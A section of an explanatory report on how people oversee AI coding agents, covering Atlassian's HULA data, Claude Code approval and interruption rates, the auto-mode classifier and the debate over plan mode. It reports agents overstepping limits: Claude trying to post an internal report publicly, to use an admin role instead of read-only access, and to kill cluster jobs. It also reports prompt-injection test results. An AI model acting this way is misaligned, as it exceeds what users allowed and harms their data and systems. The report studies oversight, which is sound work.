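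Self-reports may also overstate the value of post hoc review, because users may remember that the review caught an error without realizing the error was already in the plan they approved.

How attentive people say they are depends on the question. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.

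Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, compared what people said about reviewing code with where they looked. They showed 32 software practitioners code written by people and labelled some of it as AI-generated. Twenty participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. But an eye tracker showed that participants as a group looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex. The twenty may still have been right about their criteria, but their answers alone would not have revealed the extra time. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

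People may also fail to notice that they have stopped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed some people who kept prompting the AI and approving its actions while thinking only about whether the final result worked. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Without that error, the interviewee might not have noticed the lapse, and so might not have reported it.

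## Records from deployed products

A product can record which plans and actions its users approved, refused or interrupted, while users can only report errors they noticed. Anthropic and Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking tool Jira, have published such records from their coding agents.

### From an approved plan to merged code

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a coding agent that Atlassian built into Jira for its own engineers. An engineer picks a Jira issue, a written description of a bug or feature, and the agent lists the files it expects to change. Once the engineer has checked the list, the agent writes a plan for each file. The engineer can edit the plan or give instructions for a new one.

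The agent writes code only after the engineer approves the plan. The engineer then reviews the code and can open a pull request for colleagues to review the change before it is added to the project.

Engineers used HULA on 663 issues over two months.

| Stage reached | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| Agent produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
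| Agent produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer raised a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merged the code | 56 | 59% |

Only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. More issues dropped out when engineers saw the code (281) than when they saw the plan (94). The other 87% of approved plans were not necessarily wrong, since the agent may have carried out a good plan badly, or the engineer may have taken a few useful ideas from the code and finished the work by hand.

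The 82% approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 82 of every 100 plans are sound, and engineers approve exactly those. Now suppose only 50 are sound, and engineers approve 82% of the sound plans and 82% of the faulty ones. The approval rate is the same, but in the second case 41 faulty plans go ahead.

Engineers may also have approved plans they doubted just to see what came out, since they had to approve a plan to see any code and could easily discard the code afterward. They may have corrected other plans before approving them, which makes 82% a poor measure of the agent's first drafts.

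Other results suggest that many plans were mediocre. In a survey of 109 Atlassian engineers, 41% agreed that HULA's plans accurately matched the issue. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that 62% thought the plans identified the right files, 36% thought they matched the approach they would have taken, and 33% thought the code solved the task. These are general opinions, so they can't be matched to particular approvals.

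Before the deployment, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also tested the agent without human help on 369 completed internal issues. On average, it found 30% of the files that engineers had changed, compared with 86% on SWE-bench Verified. The internal issues had much shorter descriptions, with a median length about a quarter of that in SWE-bench Verified. In the deployment, engineers chose the issues and could add context, so the agent's plans were probably better than the 30% suggests.

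Atlassian had no easy way to tell which approved plans were wrong. Jira issues often have no matching test, and writing one takes a lot of work (Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 2025, *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents*). The researchers instead used a language model to score how closely HULA's code resembled code a person had written, and 38.5% of internal tasks got a high score. But the scores fluctuated too much to detect improvements of 1 or 2%, and correct code can differ from the human-written version.

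### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that users often click through permission prompts by reflex and look harder at plans.

This is plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A typical permission prompt concerns one routine command, while a plan contains many choices, and someone who has turned on plan mode probably expects to revise the plan. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having found an error.

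The 39% figure also does not show that Claude Code's users are stricter than Atlassian's engineers, who left 18% of plans unapproved. Atlassian counted each issue once, however many times the engineer revised the plan, while Anthropic appears to have counted each plan presented. If users rejected 39% of plans but always revised until they were satisfied, every task would still end with an approved plan, after an average of 1.6 attempts.

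An earlier report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), shows that more experienced users of Claude Code use full automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.

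Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

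The records support the change of method better than they support the claim about monitoring, because someone can stop the agent without having monitored it, for example by coming back after ten minutes away. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and these need more correction. People who found the agent frustrating may have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users a different group from the beginners.

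Users often interrupted for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, because the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

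These low rates are compatible with the survey of 203 users in which 57% said they watched the agent and intervened when needed. A user who interrupts 9% of turns has about a 61% chance of interrupting at least once in a ten-turn session, if the turns are independent. The median turn also lasts only about 45 seconds, which often leaves little time to intervene before the result appears.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, which resembles a small plan review in the middle of a run. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

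Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls made outside Claude Code, by agents that its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

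Comparable data from other developers is scarce. Anthropic's report cites Sarkar (2025) as finding that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. That finding fits the rise in automatic approval, but it concerns finished work. Atlassian later reported that HULA had produced about 900 merged pull requests, but did not say how many plans engineers had approved in the process.

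### The move to automatic screening

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative that March, first as a preview for some customers. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

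Auto mode became the default in stages in August and September 2026. On August 14, it became the starting mode for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team subscriptions. Anthropic's release notes list two further changes, on September 25 and 28, after which interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code started in auto mode on every plan and provider. Users and administrators can still choose another mode, and sessions start in manual mode for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

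Anthropic based its case for the new default partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study, where a permission prompt showed them a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Auto mode missed only six of the commands that testers blocked. Adding a human reviewer like these testers to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

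Attention also fell during the session. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence of the approval fatigue that earlier writers described. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and the dangerous commands threatened nothing they cared about, so people at work may block more of them. The article does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study.

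The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation do not keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

The evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that the agent had taken a serious harmful action without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so auto mode's rate of serious harm would look lower if the safety systems flagged more of its sessions for trivial problems.

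OpenAI's Codex has a similar setting, called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 720 prompt injection attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, down from 19.03% with full access. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks turned off, so auto mode accounted for almost none of the gap between the companies' products. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

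Automatic screening addresses only some of the errors relevant to this comparison. The classifier mainly screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, so it may never flag an agent that builds the wrong feature within the user's project.

Auto mode may let more planning errors through. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. In the spreadsheet experiment described earlier, people stated far more of their requirements when answering such questions than after reading a plan.

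Plan mode remains available, and users can make it the default for a project. But the classifier now reviews the shell commands that the agent runs while planning, which the user might otherwise have had to approve.

### The dispute over plan mode

In September 2026, as auto mode was becoming the default everywhere, the software developer Ayman Nadeem published *Plan mode is dead*. Nadeem (2026) draws on the experience of building Nuanced, a desktop coding app that helped users discuss a project, settle open questions and agree on a lasting plan before the agent wrote any code.

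Nadeem writes that a plan gives the agent precise instructions and helps people understand what they are building. Nadeem thinks the first purpose is disappearing because better models can explore a codebase and make reasonable assumptions without help, so users don't need to be asked about decisions the model can make reliably.

Nadeem considers the second purpose more important than ever but argues that plan modes serve it badly. Early users of Nuanced had little interest in its long specifications and found AI-written text tiring to read. The company responded by adding a guided tour of the important parts, which put even more text on the screen. Nadeem questions what the full document was for if people needed a short version to make it usable.

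Nuanced also required people to finish thinking before they started building. Nadeem writes that in practice, trying something out raises new questions and changes people's minds. This objection is close to Suchman's view of plans, and it is stronger than the one about reading because shortening the plan would not resolve it.

Within days, the cloud engineer Aleksei Aleinikov replied in *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026), where he pointed out that Anthropic had kept plan mode, though it was no longer the usual first step. He still recommends it for large restructurings and unfamiliar code, where a wrong approach can spread through many files. He also warns that it was never a security boundary, since it mainly blocks file edits.

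More fundamentally, a plan lets people authorize work as well as understand it, and better models do not remove the need for authorization. In the flight example, an agent may identify exactly which fares include a suitcase, but it cannot decide for the traveller that saving £40 is worth leaving at 5 a.m. Waypoint, the planning tool from Felder and colleagues, also keeps the accepted plan next to the evidence that the agent returns, so the user can compare the two.

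Nadeem could answer that people authorize little when they approve a document they have not read. The evidence on whether people read plans before approving them is mixed. Several of the programmers interviewed for Waypoint skimmed their plans, but people who reject 39% of plans are evidently doing more than clicking "yes", even if they are a group who like planning.

Nadeem's evidence comes from one unsuccessful product with long specifications, and the essay gives no figures on errors. The essay is a good argument against making everyone read a long document before work begins. It is a much weaker argument against a short plan for an expensive or irreversible task, especially if the user has to choose between options that are all technically sound.

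### A report that nearly became public

Anthropic's August article also describes three harmful actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after its upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

Plan review would probably not have revealed this problem. A plan to upload the report to an internal drive would have been sound, and the agent turned to the public site only after that upload had failed. A reviewer could have seen the danger only if the plan had included that fallback. But a reviewer could have added a limit, such as "do not send this report outside the company", which would have kept the report off the public site if the agent had obeyed it or software had enforced it.

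A user monitoring the run could have seen the upload fail and then watched more closely. But publishing a file may take a single command, which the user would have had to understand and interrupt before it finished. Deleting the file afterwards does not help if someone has already copied it.

Action confirmation would have given the user more time, because the agent would have waited for an answer. Even so, a second upload request right after a failed one might have looked like a routine retry, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user had reviewed a plan or was watching, so we know only what each check could have caught, and this user might have missed it.

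In another of the three cases, plan review would have had a better chance of catching the problem. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A reviewer who knew what the role allowed would have seen the mismatch if the plan had named the role, but not if it had described the step only as "set up billing access."

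In the third case, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A user who had left the agent to work would have had no chance to interrupt it. Anthropic selected all three cases to show auto mode working, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

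### Approval rates without known errors

Suppose a user sees 1,000 permission prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions, and approves 970. The approval rate is 97% whether the 30 refusals include all 10 dangerous actions or none of them.

Similarly, a company that knows only that users rejected 39% of plans cannot tell whether they rejected the faulty ones. It also cannot tell whether users' changes made sound plans worse, as happened in the experiment by He and colleagues.

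Interruption rates are also hard to interpret. A rise from 5% to 9% could mean that people notice more of the agent's errors, or that the agent makes more of them. Within Anthropic, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less help, but people may also have paid less attention.

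To measure detection, a company would have to know which plans and actions were wrong. It could ask experts to grade a random sample of approved and rejected plans without telling them what the user had decided, then check how each task turned out. It could also occasionally show consenting users a dangerous prompt that does nothing when approved, as Anthropic did with its testers.
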